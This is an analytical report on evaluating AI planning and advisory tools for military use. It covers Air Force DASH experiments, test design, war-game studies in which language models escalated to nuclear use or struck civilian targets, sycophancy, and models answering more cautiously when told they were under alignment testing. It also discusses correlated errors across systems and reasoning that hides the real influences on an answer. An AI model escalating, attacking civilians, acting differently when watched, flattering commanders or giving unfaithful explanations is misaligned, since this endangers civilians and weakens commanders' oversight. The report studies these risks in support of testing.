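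Programmers at the company with the 97 percent tool had also adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model, and Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Henley adds that the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. One participant described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions", which she found useful as a starting point.

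The headline comparison is also between the best machine and people in general. A fairer comparison would use the average machine or the best human team, but the Air Force has not published either figure, or the number of plans the percentages are based on.

For these reasons, 48 percent is a poor estimate of how well experienced planners perform on familiar problems. But in war, tired people also face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, and the software's reliable memory would help there too. DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat an unprepared staff at producing workable options quickly. It is also a reason not to assume that the staff's own plans are the safe choice.

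The Air Force has since combined the three functions. In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, one company's tool could pass its results to another's. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley) quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the tools. Ohlund said the data were still being analysed, though early trends again showed faster decisions (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). A further DASH event ended in September. The programme plans to move tools that pass such events onto classified networks for operational use (Edwards, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, 2026). The published accounts of both events give speeds and opinions but no accuracy figures.

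### What 97 percent means for a set of plans

Suppose each plan from a tool has a 97 percent chance of being viable, independently of the others. The chance that all ten plans in a set are viable is then 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74 percent, so about 26 percent of sets would contain at least one bad plan. If each plan had a 70 percent chance of being viable, the figure from DASH-2, about 97 percent of sets would contain at least one bad plan.

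If 3 percent of the system's plans are bad, a commander who chose one at random would have a 3 percent chance of carrying out a bad plan. But the system ranks its plans, and an error can raise a plan's rank. For example, a plan that ignores clouds includes no backup weapon for cloudy weather, so it may look cheaper and faster than one that does. The top-ranked plan could therefore have well over a 3 percent chance of being bad, so testers should measure that risk separately.

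Plans from one tool are also unlikely to fail independently. If the software ignores clouds, all ten of its plans may fail on a cloudy day. In the extreme case, where all the plans in a set succeed or fail together, 3 percent of sets would be entirely bad and the rest entirely good. Fewer sets would contain a bad plan than the 26 percent expected if failures were independent, but a commander who received a bad set would have no good plan to fall back on. A second tool, or one plan drawn up by the staff, would then help more than ten further plans from the same software.

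Errors also build up when tools work in a chain. If each of three steps is right in 97 percent of cases, and nothing corrects the errors, about 91 percent of plans will be free of them. With 13 steps, the figure falls to about 67 percent. Staff checks between steps should catch some errors, so the actual percentages should be higher. Still, a high score on one step is weak evidence that the finished plan is sound.

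### Why a viable plan may be unwise

A plan is viable if the force could carry it out, meaning that the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapon suits the target and the units can arrive on time. Whether the plan is wise depends on what it achieves and on the losses and other harm it causes, including harm that appears after the operation.

In the invented example of the town, a tool could rank the three options by weights the commander would reject, even if all three passed a viability check. It could also leave out a negotiated withdrawal because its designers had asked it only for ways to attack.

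*WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, criticizes evaluators for relying mainly on measures of tactical success. It calls for tests that also cover the legal and ethical limits on a plan.

Testing for wisdom is possible but messier. Experienced commanders could judge a mixed set of plans against a stated intent, without knowing which came from a machine. They would sometimes disagree, as the four experts in MA-Bench did, and the range of their verdicts would then be more informative than the average. A plan that half the panel would refuse to carry out needs a closer look, even if its average score is good. Language models' advice in a political crisis, where restraint may be the best plan, needs separate tests.

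### What a test before fielding should contain

Testers need scenarios that resemble the intended use, and some that are new to both the developers and the model. In the DASH and MASH events, programmers worked beside the operators and improved their tools from day to day. This is a good way to build software, but the final scores may partly reflect how well the programmers had adapted a tool to those operators and problems. A separate team should write the final problems and keep them secret until the test.

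The test also needs enough problems. To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool's plans are viable at least 97 percent of the time, a tester would need 99 successes in a row. A tool whose plans were viable exactly 97 percent of the time would have just under a 5 percent chance of achieving this. The 99 successes must come from separate problems, since 99 viable plans for one bridge are little evidence that the tool can plan a bridge over a different river.

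The simulator needs checking too. In the one used for Corbett's trial, soldiers could not take cover inside buildings, and a squad could not send scouts ahead or call for artillery. A plan developed there might do well in the simulator because of those gaps. Testers should therefore run the plans in a different simulator from the one that generated them, and try some with real troops in an exercise.

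Any realistic enemy will respond to a plan, so testing the plan against a passive enemy will probably make it look better than it is. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of enemy responses in 50 synthetic scenarios. The friendly side won 92 percent of simulated battles when the enemy made a single randomly generated response, and 82 percent when the enemy could choose the best of eight. A drop is what one would expect, but its size may not carry over to real planning tools, because the study used a simple, unvalidated model of combat and no language model.

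An enemy can also deceive the AI adviser. Testers should appoint a team that knows how the adviser works and let it use decoys, false radio traffic and planted reports to try to make the adviser recommend what the enemy wants. An adviser that performs well on genuine data may be easy to mislead, particularly if it relies heavily on one sensor.

Vidra and colleagues also found a fault in their own test software. A setting meant to change how a scenario was framed had no effect on the plans, so their first check measured its influence as exactly zero. Testers can guard against this by making a change that ought to matter, such as removing a bridge, and confirming that the recommendation changes.

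Some tests should use the data a headquarters would really have. The best DASH-3 tool worked from files that its developers had cleaned, and COA-GPT received every enemy position. A harder test would give the tool the staff's own untidy files, delay some reports, contradict others and cut off a sensor halfway through. Accuracy will fall, and the test should show whether it falls gradually and whether the tool warns its users. In MA-Bench, models did poorly at this when listing known facts, making the mistakes experts had anticipated in 44 percent of the cases where those mistakes were possible.

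People and machines have to be tested together, because the plan that reaches the troops comes from both. One useful design compares the staff alone, the machine alone and the two as a team, on matched problems with the same time limit and in varied order. The organisers can plant faulty plans among the machine's suggestions and count how many the staff catches. In the COA-GPT trial, the researchers gave the same two prepared instructions as human feedback on every plan, which showed that the model could follow corrections but not whether officers would notice what needed correcting.

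The system should be tested again whenever its underlying model changes. The Pentagon's switch of suppliers in 2026 gave users new models in an interface they already knew, and these models can differ in ways users would not expect. In MA-Bench, one model's content filter cut off nine briefs partway through, including every brief for one of the ten crises. Testing can reveal such problems before a war. A stronger model usually scored higher than a weaker one from the same family, but the two tied in one of the four pairs tested. Changes to the instructions, data feeds or default cost weights can matter as much as a new model.

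A full trial for every small update would be slow, and holding back a tool that outperforms the staff also leads to deaths. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a large set of automated problems after every change and repeat the trials with people after major ones. Testers should add new problems to the automated set regularly, or developers will end up tuning their software to it.

### Who may authorise which use

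Passing a test does not make a tool suitable for every task. CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and under what circumstances a unit may rely on a system, based on context and risk. They should also prepare their forces to change the system's settings when conditions or the tolerance for risk change. Operators need training in the tool's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination for their role. CSET also recommends certifying units regularly and sending performance data back to the specialists who test the system.

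The commander of the brigade at the bridge might authorise a tool to schedule fuel trucks after a modest test, since a bad schedule is usually easy to notice and correct. Using the same tool to propose a night crossing beside a village would need stronger evidence, including trials at night, near civilians and with poor data. If the tool had passed its tests only in open desert, the commander could still let the staff use it for ideas but forbid them to rely on its casualty estimates. The authorisation should name the software version and the task, and lapse when either changes.

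A brigade commander cannot authorise some uses of AI. Ohlund notes that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to launch a space or cyber operation, though software can include one in a plan. Each part of such a plan needs approval from the commander with authority over it. By the same reasoning, a tool whose errors could widen the war should need approval from the level of command that would be responsible for a wider war.

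The United States does not yet have a settled system for such decisions. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy, requires the Pentagon to form a cross-department team and develop a common framework for assessing AI models, with deadlines that run beyond 2026. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees whether major systems work under combat conditions. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. A commander who receives a new planning tool should therefore ask who tested it, on which version and against what kind of enemy, and should limit its use if nobody can answer.

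## How language models lean when they advise in a crisis

In some crises the best course is to wait, negotiate or give something up. To find out whether language models favour force in such cases, researchers have put them in charge of imaginary countries and counted their actions. In nearly all of these studies, the models escalated the conflict, making it more intense or widening it, sometimes to the point of using nuclear weapons. It is much less certain that an AI adviser in a real headquarters would lean the same way. The best-supported finding is that a model's recommendation can change when someone rewords the question or asks it again.

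### The first simulations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, created the design that later researchers have copied. In each simulation, one language model made decisions for eight invented nations as they dealt with one another over 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each turn, a nation could take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks and disarmament to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.

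Each action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. The researchers ran each model ten times starting from a neutral world, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack. All five models escalated early on, even in the neutral world, and none showed a statistically significant fall afterwards. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral world rose from 10.15 to 26.02, or by about 156 percent. (Rivera and colleagues give 256 percent, which is the later score as a percentage of the earlier one.) In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would let them predict these jumps.

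GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral world, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2 Chat's actions, and 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's. These models are now obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

### Rival leaders in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two of them, or two copies of one, played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each leader had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. On every turn, the model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. If a model chose an action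 at the nuclear level, an accident had a 5 to 15 percent chance of pushing that action one to three steps higher.

The models played 21 games over 329 turns. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, if only symbolically, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up just under 7 percent of choices. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

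Payne's rules rewarded escalation, however. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down a side's forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that looking weak would cause allies to defect, and another said that success required "decisive nuclear action". The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons.

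Models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain everything. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated as far as threats to destroy cities and ended in 16 turns. Real requests can also resemble Payne's briefings, as when a staff asks only how to win and describes at length what defeat would mean.

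Restraint could also lose these games. GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no set deadline, which Payne explains by saying that opponents learned they could safely push it. A commander therefore also has reason to worry about an adviser that leans towards caution, since a lean in either direction can lose a battle or a crisis.

### Which targets models choose

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the 2024 design to decisions closer to a military commander's. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each ran six nations through a 14-turn air conflict. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, with five on military targets, five on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power plants, and five on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30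 for each model, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

The law of war forbids attacks aimed at purely civilian targets. Gemini-2.5 launched at least one such attack in 16.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 percent. The region made little difference. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. The six nations in a simulation could take up to 252 actions, and choosing all of them at random would have produced 42 civilian strikes, so LLaMA-3.1 largely avoided these targets. But even if an adviser only occasionally proposes bombing a hospital, a human still needs to catch every such proposal.

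Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This may mean that models become less careful as a crisis goes on, or that they were responding to a worsening war, as a human commander might.

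Drinkall's and Payne's war games had no human players. People escalate in war games too, so counting a model's strikes doesn't show that it is worse than an officer would be. The existing comparisons mostly suggest that models are more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier war games in which people tended to be more cautious than the models, and Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those studies used older models, and whether current ones are also more aggressive than people is still an open question. Even a model that escalated as often as the average officer could do more damage, because many headquarters might consult the same model and lean the same way at once.

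### From playing a leader to advising one

A model told to play a ruthless premier may just be playing the part well, and it might answer quite differently if a staff officer asked it what to do. This objection applies to all three simulations, and researchers need to ask models for advice to answer it.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested which courses of action eight models would recommend for a named country. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, the developer of Thunderforge. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the choices, and collected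 about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their escalation answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation in 58 percent, more than any other model.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because he counted differently. His 95 percent is the share of games in which either side used a nuclear weapon on any turn, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use in 1.9 percent of decisions, each independent of the last, it would do so at least once in about 45 percent of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules, the different models and the change from playing a leader to recommending an option.

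The objection about roles therefore discredits the most frightening figures, but not the differences between models, which persisted when Jensen and colleagues asked for recommendations. An officer whose supplier replaced one model with another could get recommendations for nuclear threats nearly three times as often. Nobody can say which rate is right, since the benchmark has no answer key and some of its scenarios may justify a threat. The questions also concern national leaders, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how a model would advise a brigade commander.

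### Why the advice might lean

Rivera and colleagues suggest that the training text is partly to blame. Scholars of international relations write more about how wars escalate than about how they de-escalate, and a model trained on their work may have picked up the same imbalance. Payne adds that Cold War strategists often treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Neither tested this explanation, but a finding that Jensen and colleagues summarise is consistent with it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may show more restraint, although the models' safety training could also work differently in each language.

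The behaviour of GPT-4-Base suggests that later training also matters. Payne suspects that such training gave GPT-5.2 its restraint but that strong enough pressure can overcome it. He can't confirm this without details that only OpenAI has.

In his games the pressure came from deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. The deadline games also had different stories, including a threatened coup and an expected nuclear first strike, which may explain part of the increase. To isolate the effect of the deadline, a test would have to keep the story the same. The possibility that deadlines make a model more likely to escalate still matters to a headquarters, because officers are most likely to consult a fast adviser when time is short.

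The effect of a prompt's wording has been easier to isolate. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a war to change another government's policy. In each scenario, five factors were either high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Chupilkin gave every model all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the test with one sentence added at the start saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

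With the sentence added, average willingness to start a war fell from 20.72 to 7.29 on a scale of 0 to 100, and it fell for all 20 models. Even the higher figure is low. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 with it. This was mainly because success and domestic support lost influence, and Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the relative weight of civilian deaths. The experiment can't show why the sentence had this effect. But if testers announce that they are checking a model's values, its advice may be more cautious in the test than when officers use it.

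The assigned role matters even when a model is only advising. Seven of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear options most often when the country in question was North Korea. That may be sensible, since a weak state with few conventional options might well rely on nuclear threats, or it may reflect a stereotype from the training text. An officer who asks a model to predict North Korea's next move should consider both possibilities, because a forecast of a nuclear threat could lead the officer's own side to escalate first.

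The remaining possible explanation, that a model has nothing to lose and so no fear, can't by itself account for a difference between models and people in war games, because human players don't die in them either. It might account for a difference in a real crisis, where the people would be afraid. Payne notes that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that a model may reason about nuclear war without it.

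### Agreeing with the commander

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Training on people's ratings can encourage it, because people often rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. Chupilkin cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that models adjust their answers to what the user seems to believe.

In a headquarters, the user's beliefs are easy to infer. Suppose the brigade commander at the bridge writes, "I intend to rush it tonight. Assess the plan." A sycophantic adviser would find more merit in the night rush than if the commander had listed three plans without a preference. The commander would treat the reply as a second opinion, although it largely repeated the commander's own. A cautious commander would hear reasons for caution, so sycophancy need not favour force.

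No published result from these crisis studies directly measures sycophancy. To measure it, researchers would have to tell a model which option the commander prefers, change the preference, and see whether the recommendation follows. Jensen and colleagues included an official's opinion in their questions on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons, but they included one in every such question, so there is nothing to compare the answers with. Chupilkin's extra sentence is the nearest evidence, because it hinted at what the questioner cared about and the answers moved that way. We therefore don't know how strongly sycophancy affects military advice, but a headquarters can run the missing test itself with a few dozen questions.

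### Different answers to the same question

A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different advice. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs gave the same recommendation on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Complete agreement is a strict standard, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it in all five runs on only about 44 percent of prompts. But at least four of the five runs agreed on only 67 percent of the escalation prompts.

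In one example, Llama recommended threatening conventional force in four runs and using it in the fifth. A staff that asked once would have had a one-in-five chance of being told to attack, and that answer would probably have sounded as confident as the others. Asking five times would have given the staff about a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once.

Some of the disagreement may come from shuffling the choices, because models can favour an option for its place in the list. That would still be a problem for a commander, because the order of the options shouldn't affect the advice. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Jensen and colleagues cite, also found that rewording a crisis simulation or running it again changed models' decisions.

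### Changing the instructions

If one sentence can change a model's advice, a well-chosen sentence might correct it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this idea on the neutral scenario from 2024. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either the instructions or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They ran the game ten times for each setting.

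| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Model told to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model told to write about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a summary of research on escalation barely helped. Telling it to write down ways to calm the situation before acting cut its escalation score by more than half and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

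Their results weaken any claim that models are bound to escalate. But they tested one small model, and their scoring does not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation that did nothing while an enemy took its territory would get an excellent score, and GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's open-ended games suggest this is a real danger. An instruction to prefer de-escalation is in effect another cost weight, so the commander should know about it and agree with it.

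An instruction can also push advice toward escalation. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the scenario put the state's survival at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. An anxious officer could easily write something similar without meaning to influence the answer.

A lower temperature makes the advice more repeatable, but the staff would see the rarer recommendations less often and might mistake agreement between the answers for certainty. Even if five answers at a low temperature are identical, they can all change when someone rephrases the question.

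### Signs that advice is leaning

A staff can look for a lean without knowing how the model works. The simplest check is to ask again in a new session, because an earlier answer may influence the next one. The staff can also shuffle the options, remove the deadline, or say that the commander prefers a different plan. If the recommendation changes when the facts haven't, it doesn't settle the question, and the staff should tell the commander so. A real deadline belongs in the final request, but by then the staff will know how much of the answer's urgency came from it.

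The staff can also count the options that involve restraint. At the bridge, these might include waiting a day, offering the defenders a way out, or asking higher headquarters whether the larger force could cross elsewhere. If the list contains only different ways to attack, the staff should ask for at least one alternative, worked out as fully as the rest. Listing a restrained option may not be enough, since Payne's models had eight ways to concede and never took one. It is more useful to ask what would have to be true for waiting to be the best choice, and then check whether it is true.

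Another warning sign is a recommendation to strike that leaves out the political consequences. It should cover how allies, the public at home and the enemy's government are likely to respond. It should also cover what happens if the enemy doesn't back down, especially if the plan depends on a threat working. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, though that figure describes his games, not real wars.

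An officer who reads "limited" or "controlled" in a recommendation should also ask who would enforce the limits and whether the enemy could recognise them. When GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes on the last turn of one game, it described them as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident in the simulation then turned them into all-out nuclear war.

A model can pass all these checks and still lean towards one kind of answer however the staff asks. Putting the question to a model from another developer may expose this, because the rates of nuclear threats varied so much between models. Where the two disagree, the commander needs to make the judgement. However, they may agree only because they learned from the same books.

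## Checking a recommendation that cannot be fully explained

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect that commanders will not understand the best plans an AI adviser produces. They propose that the US military let commanders act on such plans anyway, provided that several separately built systems reach the same result. But AI models can also agree because they share a mistake, which matters a good deal for this proposal.

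### The case for trusting what nobody understands

In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant was failing to take Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi. He decided to leave his supply lines behind, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman, an able general, thought the plan would put Grant in a trap that an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to get him into. Sherman obeyed anyway, and Grant captured the city.

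Hill and Blair think advanced AI will put many commanders in Sherman's position. A system that has played millions of simulated battles may find strategies that no officer would. The more original a strategy is, the less it will resemble what officers have learned, so the best advice will often be the hardest to follow. Their example is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

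Asking the system for an explanation may not help. Hill and Blair argue that it can give a plausible one that has little to do with how it computed its advice, much as parents tell a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. A commander who rejects every plan that nobody can explain would therefore miss the most valuable ones, and could lose the war to an enemy who accepted them.

Hill and Blair propose checking the results instead of the reasoning. Before an artillery unit fires, it calculates the firing data twice, independently, and goes ahead only if the answers match within a set tolerance. Similarly, several AI systems with different algorithms or training data would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander if their answers converged. If the answers diverged, people would look for the cause, such as bad data or a biased model. Hill and Blair compare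 this human review to gunners watching where the first shell lands and correcting their aim.

The scheme doesn't require a theory of how the systems work, and it saves human attention for the cases that seem to need it. But it depends on the systems making different mistakes.

### Vicksburg and move 37 as evidence

Sherman understood where Grant's army would march and what it meant to go without a supply line, and he thought the risk too great. A staff can examine an unorthodox plan like that using its usual methods. Hill and Blair also mention that Sherman knew and trusted Grant, whereas an officer whose AI adviser recently changed supplier has no such history with it. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that armies should worry less about a model's reliability alone and more about how well it fits the people who work with it.

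Both stories also involve a strange choice that turned out well. Many other plans that looked reckless were reckless, and a commander reading a baffling recommendation doesn't yet know whether it is sound or reckless.

Go players could find out that AlphaGo's move 37 was good because the rules of Go fix the aim, both players see the whole board, and anyone can replay the position with a different move. Nobody can refight the Vicksburg campaign to see what would have happened if Grant had kept his supply lines. A commander also has to choose the aim and answer for deaths, with no rulebook for weighing them.

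Even in Go, a very strong program can have a serious hidden weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, the strongest Go software then publicly available. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although human amateurs could beat it. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 99 percent, often until one move before its position collapsed. A person would have avoided KataGo's blunders. A human check can therefore be worthwhile even when the machine plays far better than the person checking it.

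### When three systems share an error

Suppose three systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether boats can cross the river tonight, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Suppose instead that half of each system's errors come from a common cause, such as a faulty river gauge, which misleads all three in the same 5 percent of cases. The rest of their errors remain independent.

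| | All three wrong | All three agree | Wrong when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.1% | 73% | 0.14% |
| Half the error shared | 5.0% | 86% | 5.8% |

Agreement still helps, because a unanimous answer is wrong 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single system. But that is about 43 times as often as it would be if the errors were independent. The shared fault also makes the systems agree more often, so a headquarters that judged the scheme by its rate of agreement would mistake the fault for an improvement. Adding seven more systems with the same faulty gauge would not reduce the 5 percent chance of a shared error.

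Real language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies, so a headquarters that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may find that all three make the same mistakes.

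*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap, with failing models choosing the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

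Forecasts are closer to what a commander needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions about events that had already been decided. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern). Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and suggests overlapping training text and similar tuning as causes. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because the human figures come from a different study and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even among independent forecasters. However, all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

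Software experiments give the fairest test of cross-checking because each program's output is plainly right or wrong. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote code to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Yet having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups made no errors.

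Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43 percent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30 percent when all three came from the same model.

Hill and Blair are therefore right that cross-checking catches errors, but a headquarters should expect much less from it than the multiplication suggests. Military orders can also be ambiguous, as the specifications were. If the order is to "secure the bridge" and it is unclear whether that includes the far bank, three systems may misread it in the same way, and clarifying the order would help more than adding a fourth system.

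Building the systems differently doesn't guarantee different errors either. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, built a strong Go program on another kind of neural network and found that it had the same weakness as KataGo. They suspect the weakness comes from the training method, since both programs learned by playing against themselves.

All the planning systems in one headquarters are likely to use the same drone feed and intelligence reports, so an error in those sources could lead them to agree on a bad recommendation. Similarly, if an observer reports the wrong map square, two artillery crews can compute the firing data independently, agree exactly, and shell the wrong place. The gunners can then correct their aim because they see where the shell fell. But when two planning systems disagree, nobody has yet seen the result of either plan, so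 the disagreement alone doesn't show which system is wrong.

The first gate may also block the plans that Hill and Blair want to let through. A strategy too original for any officer may be too original for the other AI systems, and Grant's plan might well have lost a vote among his generals. At the second gate, the plan would then go to a person who, by Hill and Blair's own argument, can't understand it.

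It might be better to have one system propose a plan and the others look for faults in it, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. This would also make agreement easier to define. Firing data are numbers, so the staff can set a tolerance for how far they may differ, but two plans to cross upstream at times an hour apart may be practically identical or fatally different. If every system forecasts the results of the same plan, the staff can compare the forecasts as numbers.

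### Cost weights pass through both gates

Suppose three systems produce the forecasts in the earlier example of the town and recommend option A. Their agreement may be good evidence that A would kill about 60 civilians and 120 soldiers. But it doesn't support choosing A over B if all three developers made the same value judgement by setting the weight of a civilian death at 1, because the systems would recommend B if that weight exceeded 2.22.

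Different weights can also cause a false alarm. If one system counts a civilian death as 3, it will recommend B, and officers may spend an hour looking for a data error that doesn't exist. The staff should give every system the commander's weights and compare the systems' forecasts before their rankings.

### How far stated reasons reflect the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. They usually test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a note that an expert favours answer C, and pick out the cases where the model switches to C. Then they check whether its written reasoning mentions that the note influenced the answer.

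*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young then tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The average for hints that invited sycophancy was 53.9 percent. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, the part a busy commander would read. These rates are rough, because different ways of classifying the same cases gave results almost 13 percentage points apart.

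According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models that reason at length before answering do better than those that don't, but remain far from perfect. Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs the steps to reach its answer. At other times, a model keeps writing reasons long after it has settled on an answer. A worked calculation of fuel use may therefore deserve more trust than a paragraph on why one plan is wiser than another.

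Responsible-sounding reasons can also hide a change to what a source says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stuck to source documents. On one type of document, Claude's reasoning most often argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it, while GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. An officer who asked for a summary of captured enemy propaganda would want to know what the enemy wrote, including the false parts.

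This evidence supports Hill and Blair's distrust of explanations, though most of it comes from exam questions and older models. Even an explanation that is wrong about how the model reached a plan can contain a good argument for the plan. If part of the argument is that the current is slow enough for boats, a patrol can measure the current. The risk is accepting a plausible explanation without checking it. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which made-up justifications led people to accept incorrect recommendations more often.

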